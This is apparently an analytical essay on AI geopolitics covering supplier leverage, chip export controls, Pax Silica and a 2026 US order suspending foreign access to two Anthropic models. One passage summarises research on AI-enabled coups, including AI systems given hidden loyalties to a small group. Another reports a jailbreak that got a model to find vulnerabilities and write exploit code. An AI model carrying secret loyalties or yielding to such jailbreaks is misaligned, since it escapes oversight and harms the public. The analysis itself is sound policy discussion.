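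*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes a world in which this problem is everywhere. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, supposes that frontier systems become powerful enough to give their owners a decisive military and economic advantage. A country without such a system would then have to accept whatever the owners decided. In terms of the formula, he assumes that the best substitute is worth almost nothing. He accepts that critics of this view, himself included, dispute the assumption because it may turn out that "fast-followers are enough". But in June 2026 he thought the evidence was moving towards the worst case.

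The formula also leaves out what the supplier would lose. Cutting off a customer means losing sales and prompting other customers to look for alternatives. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian commentator Jo Caudron goes much further, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon without bringing down the entire world order, so the threat of domination is "nonsense". He may be right about an all-out attack on the world economy. But a government can withdraw one product from one country, or merely hint that it might, with little damage to the wider order. Governments have long used trade restrictions in this limited way.

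Customers can make threats of their own. The Netherlands has ASML's machines and China has its minerals, and a supplier that depends on a customer has to be careful how it treats that customer. Kendall wants to make Britain a "keystone" in the AI industry for this reason. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the aim as concentrating on a few things Britain does so well that others can never exclude it.

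Such counter-leverage may not last. Leicht recommends that countries look for whatever will stay scarce when intelligence is cheap. But according to the summary of his interview with Tom Reed, the United States would still have more leverage than its partners, and it would have an incentive to rebuild the missing industries at home and then do without those partners. A country that relies on being indispensable has to keep asking how long its partner would need to replace it.

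Dependence can also influence a country without any threat. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt, in the translation on Huxiu, describe governments that deliver public services with models they can't inspect, and companies that build products on an interface whose owner could change the price or withdraw it overnight. A minister in such a government may avoid annoying the supplier's government without receiving a demand. This influence is hard to measure because the evidence would be decisions that governments didn't make.

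### Who could correct the leader

Every government makes mistakes and some abuse their power, so it matters who can stop them. Foreigners have few formal ways to stop a leading AI power. They can't vote in American elections or sue the Chinese Communist Party. They can usually complain, retaliate or switch to another country's AI, but switching gets harder as the leader gets further ahead.

If the leading country is a democracy, its citizens have courts, elections and a free press as checks on power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the British research organisation Forethought study how these checks could fail. They start from the premise that anyone seizing power illegally has always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small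 group would need much less cooperation to seize power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law, for example in a largely automated army. Someone involved in building the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which might survive as other institutions adopted them and pass to the next generation of AI. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks while everyone else had only weaker ones.

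The scenario is speculative because it requires AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which no government has. It matters to the argument about unipolarity because it connects the risk of a takeover within a country to the risk of one country dominating the others, which people tend to discuss separately. If one country is far ahead of the rest, whoever takes it over inherits its lead, and foreign governments may be too weak to help the opposition or resist pressure themselves.

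Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt observe that empires rarely fall to outside enemies. More often, as Infobae summarises their argument, holding an empire together uses up its money, the consent of the people it governs or the loyalty of its elites. If AI could do the work of governing and policing, consent and loyalty would matter less, and a bad regime might survive much longer than earlier ones. Money would remain a constraint, at least while data centres are expensive.

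The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sees a similar danger even without a coup. In an interview recorded in September 2025 with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he discussed a future in which only a handful of superintelligent systems exist and effectively control robot armies and the information people see. He gave humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of reaching the future he hopes for, with international agreements on AI development and democratic processes for deciding what values such systems should have. Nobody yet knows how to give a system those values reliably, so in his account even a well-meaning leader might be unable to correct its own mistakes.

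Forethought proposes largely domestic remedies, including clear rules against training AI to serve one person, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several parts of government. All these measures could work in a world with one leading country. But they protect that country's citizens first, and a government that is lawful at home can still treat foreigners badly. Leicht thinks the checks on foreign policy are already weak. He describes American AI decisions as hurried and driven by domestic concerns, with Congress "frozen into inaction".

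### Whether more centres of capability would help

Adding more countries with advanced AI has opposite effects on different dangers.

One danger is that a dominant supplier could cut a country off. If any given supplier has a 10% chance of refusing to serve a country during a crisis, a country with one supplier has a 10% chance of losing access. With two suppliers that decide independently, the chance that both refuse is 10% of 10%, or 1%. The second supplier greatly reduces the risk because the country needs only one of them to keep serving it. The benefit is smaller if the suppliers are allies and tend to refuse together.

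Adding developers raises the risk that one of them builds a system it can't control and causes a disaster that affects everyone. If each developer has a 1% chance of doing this in a year, the yearly risk is 1% with one developer and almost 5% with five. This assumes the added developers are as careful as the first, and they may be less careful if they feel they have to catch up.

Because of the second danger, a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, rejects the choice between one leader and many. It argues that it is in no state's interest for anyone to build superintelligence, since an uncontrollable system would strip every state of its sovereignty, including the one that built it. On this view, having several centres of capability would not help, because none of them would control the result. The commentary recommends that Britain ban the development of superintelligence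 on its own soil and then assemble a coalition for a global ban.

A ban would need the agreement of the countries that are ahead, and they have the most to give up. But the commentary is right that the premise that more centres are better has a limit. The premise is convincing for ordinary dangers such as price rises, political pressure and withdrawn services, but weak for accidents with the most advanced systems, where more centres could even be worse.

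A smaller country can reduce a supplier's leverage with an adequate model that it runs on its own machines, even if that model is somewhat behind the frontier. The greatest risks of losing control come from pushing the frontier forward, so a country that follows at a distance adds less to those risks than one that tries to take the lead, though weaker models can also help criminals and terrorists.

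### The case for one careful leader

Some people think that a single leader could be the safest arrangement. A developer that is well ahead can delay a release or spend months on testing without losing its position. If several developers are close together, each has to worry that being cautious will let another take the lead. Bostrom makes a related argument that a singleton could do some good things that a divided world can't, such as preventing arms races and solving other problems that rival states create for one another, though he doesn't claim that a singleton would be good.

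The argument holds only if the leader is careful and its lead gives it spare time. The United States doesn't clearly meet either condition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the two superpowers and the other between a handful of companies. Neither race is meaningfully regulated, so only money and physical limits restrain them. Even if the United States pulled several years ahead of China, its companies would still be competing with one another. They could use the national lead to slow down only if the government made them or they agreed to do it together.

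Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a group of democracies should lead in AI. He calls this an "entente" strategy. The democracies would protect their chip supply chains, build up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. They would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to a growing number of other countries in return for support. Eventually their adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same deal.

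Amodei wants democracies to lead because he doesn't think powerful AI will automatically favour freedom. It could also strengthen autocracy by making propaganda and surveillance much more effective. If the leader will have great power over everyone else, it matters a lot whether it has elections and independent courts. He hoped the strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand, but he thought this would be very hard to achieve.

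One objection to the entente is that the United States might hold most of the power in it. The country has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance, so a coalition of democracies could easily be one leader and many customers. The June 2026 order affected users in the allied countries that would make up the entente. To restrain the leader, the other members would need something to withhold, such as ASML's machines, or enough AI capacity to manage without American models for a while. The entente is therefore not really an alternative to capability outside the United States, because it needs some of that capability to be an alliance.

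The strategy is also likely to provoke China, because it shows that China's rivals intend to become strong enough to dictate terms. That gives the Chinese government a reason to spend more, steal technology or sabotage the leading projects before they do. Amodei proposes offering China a share of the benefits, but the Chinese government has little reason to accept if it doesn't trust its rivals to keep their promises after they win.

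Some of the people who want the United States to win also have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". The article accepts that some of these people have legitimate concerns, but presents evidence that they misrepresent what China is trying to do. Anthropic would gain from a coalition that bought its models, so Amodei has an interest too. His argument that an autocracy with a decisive lead would be worse than a democracy with one doesn't depend on that interest, but the claim that China is close to such a lead, or is seeking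 one, needs independent evidence.

### A world with two empires

An obvious objection is that the world isn't unipolar. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think China and the United States have each built a new kind of empire that controls the models, chips, infrastructure and capital on which advanced AI depends. By "empire" they mean a political system in which distant territories and peoples follow a centre's orders without having explicitly consented to its authority.

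Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt base part of their case on scarcity. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, companies could copy software at almost no cost and run it on cheap, plentiful chips. AI is different because better models have required more data, parameters and compute. Developers therefore need huge amounts of energy, minerals, advanced chips and money, and whoever controls these can decide who gets AI. They compare this to the British Empire, whose power they attribute less to its territory than to its control of coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and the sterling financial system.

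They also see an imperial pattern in how AI is made. Minerals come from countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Indonesia, and workers in Kenya and the Philippines label data for a few dollars an hour. The companies at the centre use these to build AI, then sell it back at a higher price.

China's government planned its AI empire, notably in the 2017 development plan, while the American one grew out of private investment, light regulation and improvised export controls. China is short of advanced chips, and the United States is short of minerals and electricity.

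Politicians have begun to use similar language. In *The Two Empires of AI*, the British MP Tom Tugendhat and the technology executive Christopher Ahlberg argue that an independent AI power needs exceptional experts, large amounts of energy and a great deal of money, and that only the United States and China have enough of all three; the Gulf states lack the experts, and Britain lacks the energy and money. They say of DeepMind, which Google owns, that "The building is in King's Cross. The sovereignty is in Mountain View", where Google has its headquarters.

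"Empire" is a loaded word here. Most countries choose their AI suppliers and can switch if they are willing to pay for it, which was rarely true of colonies. Huxiu also objects, in its introduction to the translation, that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias. But the essay's claims about supply and dependence would be just as serious if it described two very large suppliers instead of two empires.

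Having two such suppliers only partly weakens the argument about a single leader. Neither country can expect to take over the world, since the other would resist. Each can also replace the other as a supplier. A country that is willing to use Chinese models loses less if the United States cuts it off, and China has an incentive to help because it presents its open-weight models as a global public good. Switching suppliers works best for countries that aren't close allies of either side. Britain could hardly move its defence systems to a Chinese cloud, although it could run a downloaded Chinese model on British machines for less sensitive work.

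But two powers don't necessarily correct each other's behaviour towards everyone else. Each may tolerate how the other treats its customers, as the superpowers often did in the Cold War. Aditya Vashistha writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A rivalry between two powers could also lead to war, a risk that a single leader might not face. Both need the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think a war over the island is still possible.

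The arrangement may not last. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt propose that a great power can have only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. The big American technology companies have committed more than $600 billion to capital spending for 2026, while the US federal government spent more on interest on its debt in 2024 than on defence. Bloomberg has reported a preliminary Chinese plan to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, and China's local governments already have trillions of dollars of hidden debts.

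Infobae lists four possible futures from the essay. The challenger may overtake the incumbent, the incumbent may exhaust itself, innovation may stall in one of the two countries, or one may face a revolt at home, for instance against data centres in Texas and Utah. If any of these happened to only one country, the other would lead alone. The case for preparing for a unipolar world therefore holds even though the world isn't yet unipolar.

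### What a weak third pole could change

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think that a country below a certain minimum of energy, capital and compute can't compete at all. Leicht agrees about his worst case, in which frontier AI turns out to be decisive and the United States unreliable. He thinks a country would then have to compete with methods known to work, and that anything less would be "sovereignty theatre".

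Others want a third group of countries to organise around different aims. Grand Continent's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), written before that year's AI summit in Delhi, calls for a new non-aligned movement built on a shared, open AI stack. Caudron wants Europe and other middle powers to work over the long term towards the most useful applications instead of racing to build the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* rejects full self-sufficiency as too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. It defines sovereignty as the ability to act strategically and make real choices.

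The threshold that Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt describe applies to countries competing for first place, not to a country that only wants to be able to refuse unreasonable demands. In the leverage example, a model with 70% of the value of the best one reduced the supplier's leverage by 70%, even though it was far from the frontier. Several countries could share the cost of such a model, and each would get its full benefit in a dispute.

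A weak third pole would do much less about the gravest dangers. It couldn't defend its members against a country with a decisive military advantage or prevent an accident in someone else's laboratory, and it would do little for people living under an AI-enabled dictatorship in the leading country. It would be useful mainly in disputes over trade, regulation and access, which are less dramatic than the scenarios in Bostrom's book but much more likely in a given year.

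Even for those disputes, the third pole would need independent computing infrastructure as well as its own model. If the model runs in data centres that an American company operates, one order from Washington could cut off both the original and the backup. A model on machines the country already owns would keep running, but it would fall further behind newer models each year. The members would have to keep training replacements, which would require a continuing supply of chips.

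## How chip export controls work and how other countries respond

American export law covers almost every advanced AI chip, including those made in Taiwan for European customers. A country that wants to keep training its own models therefore depends on rules that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can rewrite at short notice. BIS has made major changes every year since 2022, and its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

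### From a listed chip to a licence

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that may need an export licence, and each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, and the computers that contain them are under 4A090. The entries describe performance instead of naming products, so they also cover new chips that meet the description.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying it. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the group at 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence anywhere outside the United States, even if the chips are going to Kuala Lumpur rather than Beijing,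 according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS can still approve exports that need a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", it rejects applications unless there is an unusually good reason to approve them, while under "case-by-case review" it considers each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy rather than the list.

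TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so the controls would achieve little if they applied only to goods made in America. The *foreign direct product rule* extends them to chips made abroad. A foreign-made chip is covered if it meets the performance threshold and is the product of American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself a product of American technology or software. Advanced chip factories all use some American tools, so the rule covers practically every advanced chip, whoever designed it. A German company that sold a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer could break American law even if the chip had never been in the United States. Foreign companies mostly comply because BIS can put them on its Entity List, which cuts them off from American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote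 Access* (2026), the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing kept its worldwide scope in the November 2026 changes.

### Calculating total processing performance

The main threshold uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which BIS introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to replace a similar measure that exporters had found unclear:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

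MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula has a 2 because this counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The formula includes it to keep the comparison fair, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

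Manufacturers' data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The H200 has the same TPP because it is the same processor with more and faster memory.

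Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

That is less than half the threshold and just below 2,400, where a lighter set of controls begins. A separate test divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to catch smaller chips that are very powerful for their size. The H20 scores about 2.9, and the lighter controls would have applied at 3.2. Nvidia clearly designed the chip with the rule in mind.

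Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't include memory. Nvidia's H20 has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running trained models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 despite its low TPP, but relented that summer.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200 deal

BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of China, but Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it should now keep "as large a lead as possible". BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of advanced computers in military planning, surveillance and weapons design, including nuclear weapons. It also said China's policy of fusing its civilian and military industries made it hard to tell which customers were harmless.

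The 2022 threshold covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly. BIS redrew the threshold in October 2023 to cover them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the list and issued two more foreign direct product rules. That package aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

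In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world. Eighteen close partners would have faced few limits, and arms-embargoed countries would have got almost no chips. Most other countries, including Poland and Portugal, would have had a basic national allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (about 50,000 H100s) up to 2027. The rule would also have controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It took 18 months to write a replacement.

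In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with 25% going to the government.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200. JD Supra (2026) puts the ceiling at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, which narrowly includes AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, and excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The exporter has to show that American customers have enough supply, and shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity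 sold to those customers. Buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips.

The testing requirement also helps the US government collect its money. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if they go to China from anywhere except the United States. A chip from Taiwan bound for China therefore has to pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25% import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is presumably why the government doesn't charge the buyer when the chip leaves.

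### The November 2026 rule

The rules on sales left a large gap, because Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips as demand in China fell. Many of the chips went into data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers.

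BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That limit equals roughly 760 H100s (about 15,800 TPP each), far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked sites. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

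Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except those to certain preapproved buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on trained models.

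BIS's most contentious claim in the document is that its 2023 rule already barred exports to data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user. It urges companies that made such exports to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it did not think it already had that authority.

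The rule may change again, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 2027. BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the text, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided.

### What the controls have done to China

The controls have clearly reduced China's compute, but the H200 episode shows how hard it is to measure by how much. Saif Khan, a former Biden White House official, estimated that the January 2026 rule would let about two million H200-class chips into China, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. China had 11% to 15% of the world's AI compute, which totaled the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, so its share equaled 1.9 to 2.6 million H100s. These figures come from different dates and methods, but they suggest that the two million chips would have roughly doubled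 China's AI compute.

Far fewer chips arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Financial Express in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Another 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That number may be wrong, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. If it is right, Nvidia must have booked most of those sales in other quarters or not at all. In November 2026 the company said it had stopped shipping the chips but didn't explain why.

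By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. But Chinese officials told some companies they would approve purchases only in special cases such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Ten companies later got American approval but held back after guidance from their own government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Beijing was worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through the United States. That route, which let Washington collect its 25%, may therefore have helped prevent the sales.

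Smuggling makes up for some of the lost supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Renting chips abroad was probably a larger source of compute than smuggling, and until November 2026 most companies thought it was legal. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting to buy the same chips.

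China's own chip production is growing from a low base. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone whose processor, made by the Chinese company SMIC, was far more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. AI chips are larger than phone processors and harder to make in quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Even if each one had matched an H100, they would have added only about 1% to the world's compute. Kessler had a reason to give a low number, because it made the controls look effective, and output has probably risen since then. But the orders for two million H200s suggest that Chinese companies didn't consider the domestic chips an adequate replacement.

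Chinese models have done much better than Chinese chips, and by March 2026 they had almost caught up with the best American models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the controls failed. R1, one of China's best-known successes, was based on a model that DeepSeek reported training with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to get around the 2022 threshold, and could sell it to China legally until BIS closed the gap. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve, and serving them takes many more chips than training one model.

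People who think the controls preserved the American lead can point to the shortage of compute in China and the trouble its companies took to rent chips abroad. Others think the controls mainly sped up China's switch to domestic chips. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, as its 2014 chip fund and 2017 AI plan show, but the controls gave Huawei customers, because Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy an inferior domestic chip while they could rely on getting Nvidia's.

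Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China to keep Chinese developers on American technology. Kessler defended the H200 rule in similar terms in a BIS statement (2026). Beijing's refusal counts against this argument, because a government that turns away chips its companies want won't easily become dependent on them. Huang could reply that the offer came three years too late, after China had learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers.

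Both readings can be true, because the shortage came first and substitution takes longer. Which matters more depends on when AI becomes strategically decisive. If that happens in the next few years, a temporary shortage in China could greatly benefit the United States. If it takes 20 years, the protected home market that Huawei gained may matter more.

### A reason for other countries to build

Chip controls are a form of AI nationalism, since the United States uses them to keep an advantage in AI for its own ends. In 2023 BIS denied that they were protective trade measures and gave military reasons for them. That defence is harder to make now, because a 25% tariff doesn't make a chip less dangerous in Chinese hands, and the H200 rule gives American buyers priority. In the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, the licence requirement also exempts chips for companies with American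 headquarters, as long as the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia without the chip licence that a Malaysian company would need.

The controls also give every other government a reason to want its own AI capacity. In January 2025, that Malaysian company faced a national cap on chips, which was gone by May. Eighteen months later, it needed a licence and proof of who owned its customers, and had to worry about whether business it had done since 2023 was illegal. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so its owners can't easily adjust to rules that change this often.

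Export controls can stop a country from building its own AI capacity even when it has an excellent reason to do so. Designing a national chip doesn't get around the controls, because the designer almost certainly needs TSMC or Samsung to make it, and the foreign direct product rule covers both. The November rule makes this harder by requiring a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is above the threshold unless it can show otherwise. The rule also leaves fewer ways to show this for chips from designers outside a group of trusted countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved, although Israel is a close American ally.

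Most governments are cooperating with Washington, at least for now. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. BIS has discouraged resistance by threatening import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. China has more room to resist. Its commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule, which might resemble its earlier restrictions on gallium and germanium.

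### The American AI exports programme and Pax Silica

Export controls alone would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, so the United States also promotes its own AI exports. Under a programme that Trump ordered in July 2025, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages of AI technology for particular countries. The packages it selects can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic support, though they still need any export licences that the law requires. Buying a package is much easier for a government with little expertise than assembling a system from parts. But it also makes the country dependent on American companies at several layers of the stack at once, so changing supplier later would be expensive.

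Pax Silica (roughly "silicon peace") is the diplomatic counterpart to export controls. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Australia, Finland, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and Britain were members by June 2026, when the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed. The Dutch signature was particularly useful to the United States because ASML is a Dutch company. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, a Polish news report, 24 signatories were expected by the end of that week. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to join.

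France had objected to Pax Silica, according to a Euronews report cited in Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. It reportedly described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's plan to depend less on foreign technology. Tao was writing for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with good reason to publicise a quarrel between Western allies. But Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, sees much the same conflict, though he supports the initiative. He told the *Financial Times* that it would help shape an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, which emphasises digital sovereignty. He thinks digital sovereignty can lead countries to spend money on duplicate, inefficient systems.

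Helberg is right that duplication is expensive. The EU signed the declaration despite French resistance. The European Commission pointed out that it isn't legally binding, which makes it easier to sign but also means members can't rely on it if the United States restricts their supply.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduces in *Secure Foundations* (2026). It commits them to "reducing excessive dependencies" and, among other things, sets up working groups on supply chains and security. (It refers throughout to "super intelligence", which a presidential order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in American government documents.) The signatories included Israel, the Emirates and Singapore, but no EU country. BIS (2026) announced its new rule the same day. Singapore, which had just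 pledged to protect sensitive technology together with the United States, was now on the list of countries where BIS suspects that chips are diverted.

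## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models

Chip controls limit what a country can build. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the same body of law to bar foreigners from finished AI models, Anthropic's newest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the ban 18 days later.

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against requests that could help hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards because Anthropic offered it only under a programme called Project Glasswing, to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

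Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality while they were using the models, so it switched both off for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

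### The dispute over the reason

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He gave no technical details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards through prompting.

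Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the method. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the work with other models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the exploit code. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order didn't keep Chinese intelligence from doing anything described in the Amazon report, because a Chinese model could do the same work.

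Officials may have had the broader worry that a minor jailbreak could be a warning of a serious one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and that only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the same abilities. It also thinks that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak at some point, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

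The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. The administration says Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has described those tests in public, and it has an obvious interest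 in the results, but the government hasn't helped its case by keeping its evidence private.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This history doesn't prove that the order was a reprisal, but it does mean that a hospital in Toronto couldn't tell whether it had lost the model because of a security risk or because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government.

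### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, according to Lawfare. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department had often sent them to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

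Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because the order also covered Canadians and Danes.

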